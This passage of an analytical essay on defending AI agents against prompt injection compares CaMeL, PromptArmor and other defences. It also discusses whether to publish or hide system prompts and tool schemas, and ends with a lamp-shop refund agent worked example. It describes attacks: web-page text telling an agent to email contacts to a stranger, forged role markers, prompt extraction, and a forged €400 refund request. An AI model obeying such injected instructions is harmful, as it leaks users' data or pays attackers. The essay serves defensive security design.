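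The restriction rules out some of the most useful things an agent can do. An email assistant is designed to have all three abilities, since it reads private messages, receives messages from strangers and sends replies. A developer could let it write drafts but not send them, or block it from sending anything after it reads a stranger's message in the same task. With either choice, the assistant can't answer routine mail on its own.

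The problem is harder for users who connect their own tools, because each tool may be safe separately and its developer can't know what else the user has installed. Willison therefore advises these users to avoid the combination altogether. He doesn't trust products that promise to detect injections, and points out that stopping 95 percent of attacks is a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep trying.

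Blocking an agent's communication with outsiders also protects only against data theft. The agent can still delete files, cancel an appointment or open a window on an attacker's instructions, so it needs permission checks as well.

### CaMeL: separating control from untrusted data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed a more flexible restriction called CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL lets outside text supply information to the agent but not decide which steps it takes. One model, the planner, reads the user's request and, before seeing any outside content, writes a short program to carry it out. Another model, which has no tools, reads the outside content and extracts the values the program needs. An interpreter then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks that origin against security rules before every tool call.

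Suppose a user asks an agent to find a dentist's next free appointment online and add it to the calendar. The planner writes a program that fetches the web page, extracts the date and creates a calendar entry. The page also contains an instruction to email the user's contacts to a stranger. This instruction may influence the model that reads the page, but that model can only return a value for the date, and the program has no step that sends an email. An attacker who knew the prompts, the schemas and even the program still couldn't add that step.

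The attacker can still lie about the date, because CaMeL can't verify that a web page is accurate. The case is harder when the user asks the agent to send a document to an address on the page, because the program then includes an email step and the attacker may control the recipient. The security rules have to block the message or ask the user, so CaMeL's protection depends partly on how well those rules are written.

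Planning before reading makes the agent less adaptable. A user might ask it to handle the requests in an email, or to fix a program whose error message it hasn't seen. An ordinary agent reads the text and then decides what to do, but CaMeL's planner has to plan for the possible steps in advance.

The planner also needs better documentation than an ordinary agent does, because it must write code to handle a tool's result before seeing it. An ordinary agent can work out the format when the result arrives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, found that the tool descriptions in two benchmarks did not specify the format of the results. The researchers had to add the missing formats to every description before the agents were reasonably useful, as had also been necessary in the original evaluation of CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* treats this as a modest task that developers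 need to do only once for each set of tools.

A later test suggests that defences can make an agent much less useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared several defences on newly generated injection cases. Attacks succeeded 17.5 percent of the time with no defence and 2.5 percent with CaMeL, but CaMeL left the agent's utility at only 27.5 percent. A filter called PromptArmor allowed 7.5 percent of attacks and kept utility at 90 percent. A detector based on the DeBERTa language model also allowed 7.5 percent, with utility at 40 percent.

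All of these percentages are consistent with 40 test cases. If there were 40, one attack succeeded with CaMeL and three with PromptArmor, which is too small a difference to rank them on security. CaMeL's attack success rate may also be low partly because its agent completed few tasks of any kind. The difference in utility is much larger and unlikely to be chance, though CaMeL's utility might improve with fuller tool descriptions or a planner better suited to writing programs.

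PromptArmor seems to offer the better trade-off between security and usefulness in this test, but a filter can only stop attacks it detects, and an attacker who knows the filter can search for wording it misses. An attacker who knows CaMeL's design still can't add a step to the program. That protection could justify the loss of usefulness for an agent that moves money or handles medical records, but there is little reason to accept the loss for an agent that only summarises public web pages.

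## Should developers keep the interface secret or publish it?

CaMeL and a sound permission check work just as well when the attacker has read every prompt and schema. A developer with such protections can publish the interface at little risk, or hide it as an extra obstacle. The choice matters more for the many agents with weaker protections, because attackers may be able to use what they learn.

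### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers faced a similar choice in the nineteenth century. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher meant for long-term military use. One was that the system must not require secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another was that correspondents could remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Cryptographers now use "Kerckhoffs's principle" to mean that security should depend on a replaceable key and not on a hidden design.

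Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the shared apparatus, such as tables, codebooks and machines. Many people in an army have to hold these, so the enemy could capture them in any engagement. Under his principle, designers should assume that the enemy has the apparatus, but they need not hand it over.

An agent's system prompt, tool schemas and message format resemble the apparatus of a cipher system. They are the same in every copy of a product, and a vendor can't replace them overnight without changing how the agent works. Credentials for outside services, private signing keys and the random markers some harnesses generate for each request are more like the cipher's keys, because a developer can replace them after a leak without changing the design.

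Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 MCP specification, includes guidance on a secret of this kind. A server may give an agent a "handle", a string that identifies something the server has stored, such as a shopping basket. If the server authenticates its callers, the handle only identifies the basket, and the server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use it. If the server has no authentication, anyone with the handle can use the basket, so the handle should be short-lived, and it should be long and random, like a version 4 UUID. A version 4 UUID has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values, so knowing the format doesn't help anyone guess a handle.

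The analogy with ciphers fails because no key determines whose instructions a model follows the way a cipher's key determines who can read a message. FATH's secret tags, for example, were equally hard to guess on both models in its tests but fully protected only one. Developers can apply Kerckhoffs's principle to the software around a model but not to the model itself, because the model has no replaceable secret on which its resistance to injection could depend.

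### The case for secrecy

A developer can favour secrecy even if the text may eventually leak. If the credentials and permission checks are already outside the prompt, keeping the rest private has little downside and may slow some attackers down. The developer can also release a schema later, but can't take back one that others have copied.

The best evidence for keeping the interface secret concerns the message format. Forged messages succeeded far more often against open models when they used the right template, so an attacker who has to guess the template loses an advantage. The evidence for hiding tool names is much weaker, though hiding them may force an attacker to make more attempts if the agent has unusual tools.

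Failed attempts can also reveal the attacker. An operator who sees one account ask about the agent's instructions 200 times can slow that account down or suspend it. *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from the security training company SecureFlag, recommends rate limits partly because they give operators time to notice this kind of probing.

The benefit of secrecy depends on where the attacker probes. Quarkslab's testers made 130 failed attempts on their client's support assistant before they found a method that worked, and an alert operator could have noticed them. Someone who extracts a coding agent's prompt on their own computer gives the eventual victim no warning, although the company that hosts the model might see the requests. An attacker who finds the prompt in a public collection doesn't need to make any queries.

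Secrecy is most clearly useful for rules that detect abuse. Suppose a shop sends every customer's third refund request to an employee. Code can enforce that rule perfectly, but a fraudster who knows it will stop at two requests. Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't help here, because the rule works partly by surprise and the shop has no key to keep secret instead.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, also wants some rules kept confidential. Its *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* gives the example of a bank whose chatbot reveals a daily transaction limit of $5,000 and a loan limit of $10,000. This is a poor example. If the bank's payment system enforces the transaction limit, a customer who knows it still can't exceed it, and the bank would normally tell customers the limit anyway. If only the prompt enforces it, hiding the figure barely helps, because a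 customer could ask for $6,000 and persuade the model to agree.

Secrecy has more drawbacks when the developer asks the model to guard the prompt. According to a post on tianpan.co (2026), a practitioner's blog, such instructions make a model refuse harmless questions, fail to stop a determined attacker and reveal that there is something to find. The post gives no data, but its claim about determined attackers fits the extraction tests by Zheng and colleagues, in which a simple instruction to keep the prompt secret made little difference. A developer who wants the modest benefit of secrecy can leave the prompt unpublished and filter what the agent displays, without telling the model to be evasive.

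### The case for publication

Outsiders can only review what they can see. Because the tokenizer files were public, the two 2026 surveys of tokenizers could find control tokens that publishers had failed to register properly. Within days of the Claude Code source release, researchers found a case in which the agent stopped enforcing its deny rules.

Attackers can read the same material and exploit a flaw before users install a fix. Outside review therefore helps only if competent people do it and the developer responds. Neither policy is enough by itself. OpenAI publishes the template for gpt-oss and keeps GPT-4o's secret, yet Chang and colleagues' attacks, which forged messages in the gpt-oss template, often succeeded against both models on AgentDojo.

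Some interfaces, such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), have to be public because outside developers build on them. That reason doesn't apply to a system prompt or to a company's internal refund tool, which no outsider needs to call. Similarly, a version of the MCP specification from before July 2026 documented the whole message format but deliberately limited what servers could see of the prompts when they asked the client's model to generate text.

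Publication can also help users decide what to permit. The same version advises that users should understand what each tool does before they authorise it, which is difficult if the description is hidden. But in practice, few users see much of this information. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported on its blog in March that no MCP client let users filter tools by their declared behaviour or showed those declarations when asking for approval.

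A developer who expects strangers to read the prompt is also less likely to put a password in it or leave the model in charge of a spending limit. This may be the most valuable effect of publication, but a developer can get much of it without publishing, by reviewing the prompt as if it were already public. A developer who assumes the prompt is public will also test the system better, by trying attacks that adapt to the defence, as Nasr and colleagues did.

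### Guidance from OWASP and MCP

OWASP's 2025 entry advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Attackers can work out many of its rules by using the application, without seeing its wording. OWASP says the real problem is usually that the developer put a credential in the prompt or relied on the prompt for a decision that ordinary code should make. If an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends using several agents, each with only the permissions it needs.

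OWASP published a new edition of its list on 4 August 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports. The new edition broadened the entry on system prompts to "hidden context exposure", which Akamai counts among the most notable changes. According to SC Media, which produced its article in partnership with the OWASP project, hidden context now includes tool schemas, developer instructions and policy information. Developers should assume that attackers can discover all of it, keep credentials out of it, and not use it as the sole control on what a user may do. This advice still allows secrecy as an additional layer.

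SecureFlag's guide treats leaked schemas as a more serious risk. It describes an attacker who obtains no credentials but learns specific tool names and parameters to target. That advantage is plausible, though the experiments on GPT-4o produced no good evidence of it. The guide's advice to keep authorisation requirements and role hints out of tool descriptions is better founded, because a model that reads "managers only" may accept a stranger's claim to be a manager.

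The MCP specification addresses a different question of trust, which is whether an agent should believe a tool's description. Tools can carry optional labels, called annotations, which state, for instance, that a tool only reads data or that its changes are destructive. Clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. According to Model Context Protocol, a server can label a tool read-only and then delete the user's files. If a label is missing, the client should assume that the tool can make destructive changes and reach outside systems.

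Publishing a description therefore lets people inspect it but doesn't make it true. The blog post recommends network controls or sandboxing, which confines a program to a restricted environment, for guarantees. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), likewise treats authentication, authorisation and input validation as necessary but not sufficient against the new risks of agents.

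Developers differ in what they publish. xAI, Google and OpenAI have each published the system prompt of at least one product, while Anthropic meant to keep the source of Claude Code closed. OpenAI documents the message format of only its open models. These choices seem to depend more on whether the product is open source than on any judgement about prompt injection.

### Does extracting a prompt count as a vulnerability?

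Companies with bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report security flaws, have to answer this question in writing. Microsoft does not count extracting or reconstructing a service's system prompt, by any method, as a vulnerability. It does count extracting other users' confidential inputs, and rates the severity as "Important". It gives a "Critical" rating to an injection that steals another user's data without any action by that user.

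Microsoft's bug bounties follow the same logic. Its *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $250 to $30,000 for qualifying reports but typically pays nothing for attacks that aim to leak the system prompt, and its programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot has the same exclusion. This is stricter than its earlier position in Microsoft (2023), which based the severity of such flaws on how sensitive the affected data was and gave the system prompt as one example of that data.

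Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt extraction only when the extracted text contained sensitive information. It later launched a separate AI programme. According to SecurityWeek, that programme excludes prompt injections and jailbreaks on their own but includes attacks that modify a victim's account or data. OpenAI accepts reports of model outputs that return proprietary information related to reasoning, and of flaws that expose its other proprietary information. That category is broad enough to cover a hidden prompt, although OpenAI may not apply it that way.

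A bounty rule shows what a company will pay for, which is not the same as what helps an attacker. A leaked prompt can help an attacker prepare an injection and still earn no bounty, because the company would rather pay for the injection that does the damage. Under Microsoft's blanket exclusion, a report about a leaked prompt may not be pursued even if the prompt contains a working password, so a researcher who finds one should report it as an exposed credential.

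### Changing names and formats for each deployment

A developer could try a middle course and give every deployment its own tool names, argument names or message markers, so that details extracted from one copy would not match another. This addresses the main weakness of mass-market coding agents, which is that an attacker can study their own copy to attack someone else's.

The names in an agent's interface have to vary enough that an attacker can't learn the victim's names by using the agent themselves. A coding agent could use different names on each computer, so the attacker's copy would reveal nothing about the victim's. A public support agent serves the attacker and everyone else from the same deployment, so its names would have to change with each conversation.

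Renaming tools probably wouldn't stop many injections, because the model can still find the right tool in the current schema. When Karamchandani and colleagues gave a tool a threatening name, AgentDojo attacks that needed it succeeded about as often as before, but the agent may have completed fewer of the users' own tasks. Neutral synonyms might interfere less with those tasks, and random strings, which don't describe a tool's purpose, might interfere more.

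Changing the markers in the message format could hinder attackers more than renaming tools, because attackers gain much more from correct markers than from correct tool names. But the model learned its template in training and does much worse with another. Giving each customer a different format would therefore require additional training for each one, and the formats would have to differ a lot, since forgeries in a similar template can also work.

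Per-request tags in the prompt, as in FATH, avoid the retraining, but they noticeably lowered the quality of ordinary answers from both older models in FATH's tests. Newer models might lose less quality.

MCP also limits where the variation can happen. Under the July 2026 specification, a server's list of tools must not vary between connections, though it may depend on the caller's permissions. Servers should also return the list in a consistent order, partly so that model providers can reuse their processing of an unchanged prompt. Changing tool names with every conversation would prevent some of that reuse.

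The harness could still rename tools after receiving the list. Model Context Protocol already recommends similar changes, such as adding a server identifier to each name, when two servers offer tools with the same name. But the harness would have to translate every call back before running it, which adds another place where the call a user approves can differ from the call that runs.

The benefit lasts longer if the agent rarely reveals its current names. Suppose each of an attacker's queries independently has a 2 percent chance of revealing them. The chance of at least one success in *n* queries is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which passes 50 percent at 35 queries and reaches 90 percent at 114. If the operator changes the names daily and cuts off each account after ten suspicious queries, an attacker has an 18 percent chance of learning the day's names with one account and an 87 percent chance with ten.

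Kerckhoffs disagreed with contemporaries who thought an army could accept a breakable cipher because it could change the key at will. He replied that nobody should count on changing keys reliably through a long campaign, and that an enemy who worked out a key could instantly read every other message written with it. Tool names that change daily have the same weakness. A tag that lasts for one request does better because it usually expires before an attacker can reuse it.

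Varying the names might therefore be worth trying for a coding agent that people install, if tests show that doing so doesn't make the agent worse at users' tasks. It would help a public support agent much less.

### Sorting the parts of a support agent

Suppose an online lamp shop runs a support agent on an open model. The agent looks up orders and issues refunds through a refund service, an ordinary program that the shop controls. Customers can return lamps within 30 days. The agent may refund up to €60 by itself, and staff decide on larger refunds. The shop also has an unannounced rule that staff review a customer's third refund in 90 days.

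In the first draft, the developer puts everything in the system prompt, including the secret key for the payment company. The refund tool's schema has fields for the order number, the amount and whether a manager has approved the refund, and the model fills in all three.

The payment key has to come out of the prompt. The refund service can hold it, since the model never needs to see it. The approval field has to be removed too, because a customer who learned of it, or who just wrote that a manager had agreed, might get the model to mark a refund as approved. The service should instead check for approval in the system where staff record their decisions.

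The €60 limit also belongs in the refund service. Once the service enforces it, the shop can include it in the prompt, so that the agent can explain the policy, and publish it on its website. The rule about third refunds is different because it is less effective when customers know it. The model only has to be told that a request has gone to staff for review. It can't disclose a rule it was never given, so the shop has a realistic chance of keeping this one secret. A fraudster could discover it by experiment, but each attempt would require a real order and leave a record.

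| Part of the agent | Where it belongs | What an attacker gains by learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Payment key | Never in the prompt; held by the refund service | Access to payments until the shop replaces it |
| Managers' approvals | Never in the prompt or schema; read from the staff system | Nothing, without access to that system |
| Third-refund rule | Never in the prompt; enforced by the refund service | A way to avoid review |
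| Prompt wording, tool names and schemas | Withheld, for a modest benefit | More precise injections, within the service's limits |
| 30-day policy and €60 limit | Published, and enforced by the refund service | Nothing that customers don't know |
| Message format | Already public with the model | The ability to forge role markers |

The shop has no particular reason to publish its tool names and schemas, because no outsider builds on them. It can keep them private by removing raw tool calls from what customers see, but it shouldn't put much effort into this. It also shouldn't tell the agent to refuse questions about its abilities, since customers have a legitimate interest in knowing that the agent can issue refunds.

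The shop can't hide the message format, because anyone can download the model and its template. It should make sure that typed markers can't become control tokens, and test how the model reacts to text that only looks like them. If the shop used a closed model, the provider would decide whether to publish the template and would do much of this work.

Suppose everything except the payment key leaks, and a customer forges a message that convinces the model it must refund €400. The model calls the refund service, which passes the request to staff because it exceeds €60. A forged request for €60 would go through if the order was eligible. Since the third refund in 90 days goes to review, a hijacked agent can pay one customer at most €120 in that period without staff seeing it. The same limit would apply to an attacker who had never read the prompt, and the shop can lower it if €120 is too much.

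Order lookups need their own check. Order numbers are printed on parcels, so the service should confirm that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, whatever number the model supplies. If the shop later offered order tracking through MCP so that customers' own assistants could follow a delivery, it would have to publish that tool's schema, but it could keep the refund tool private.
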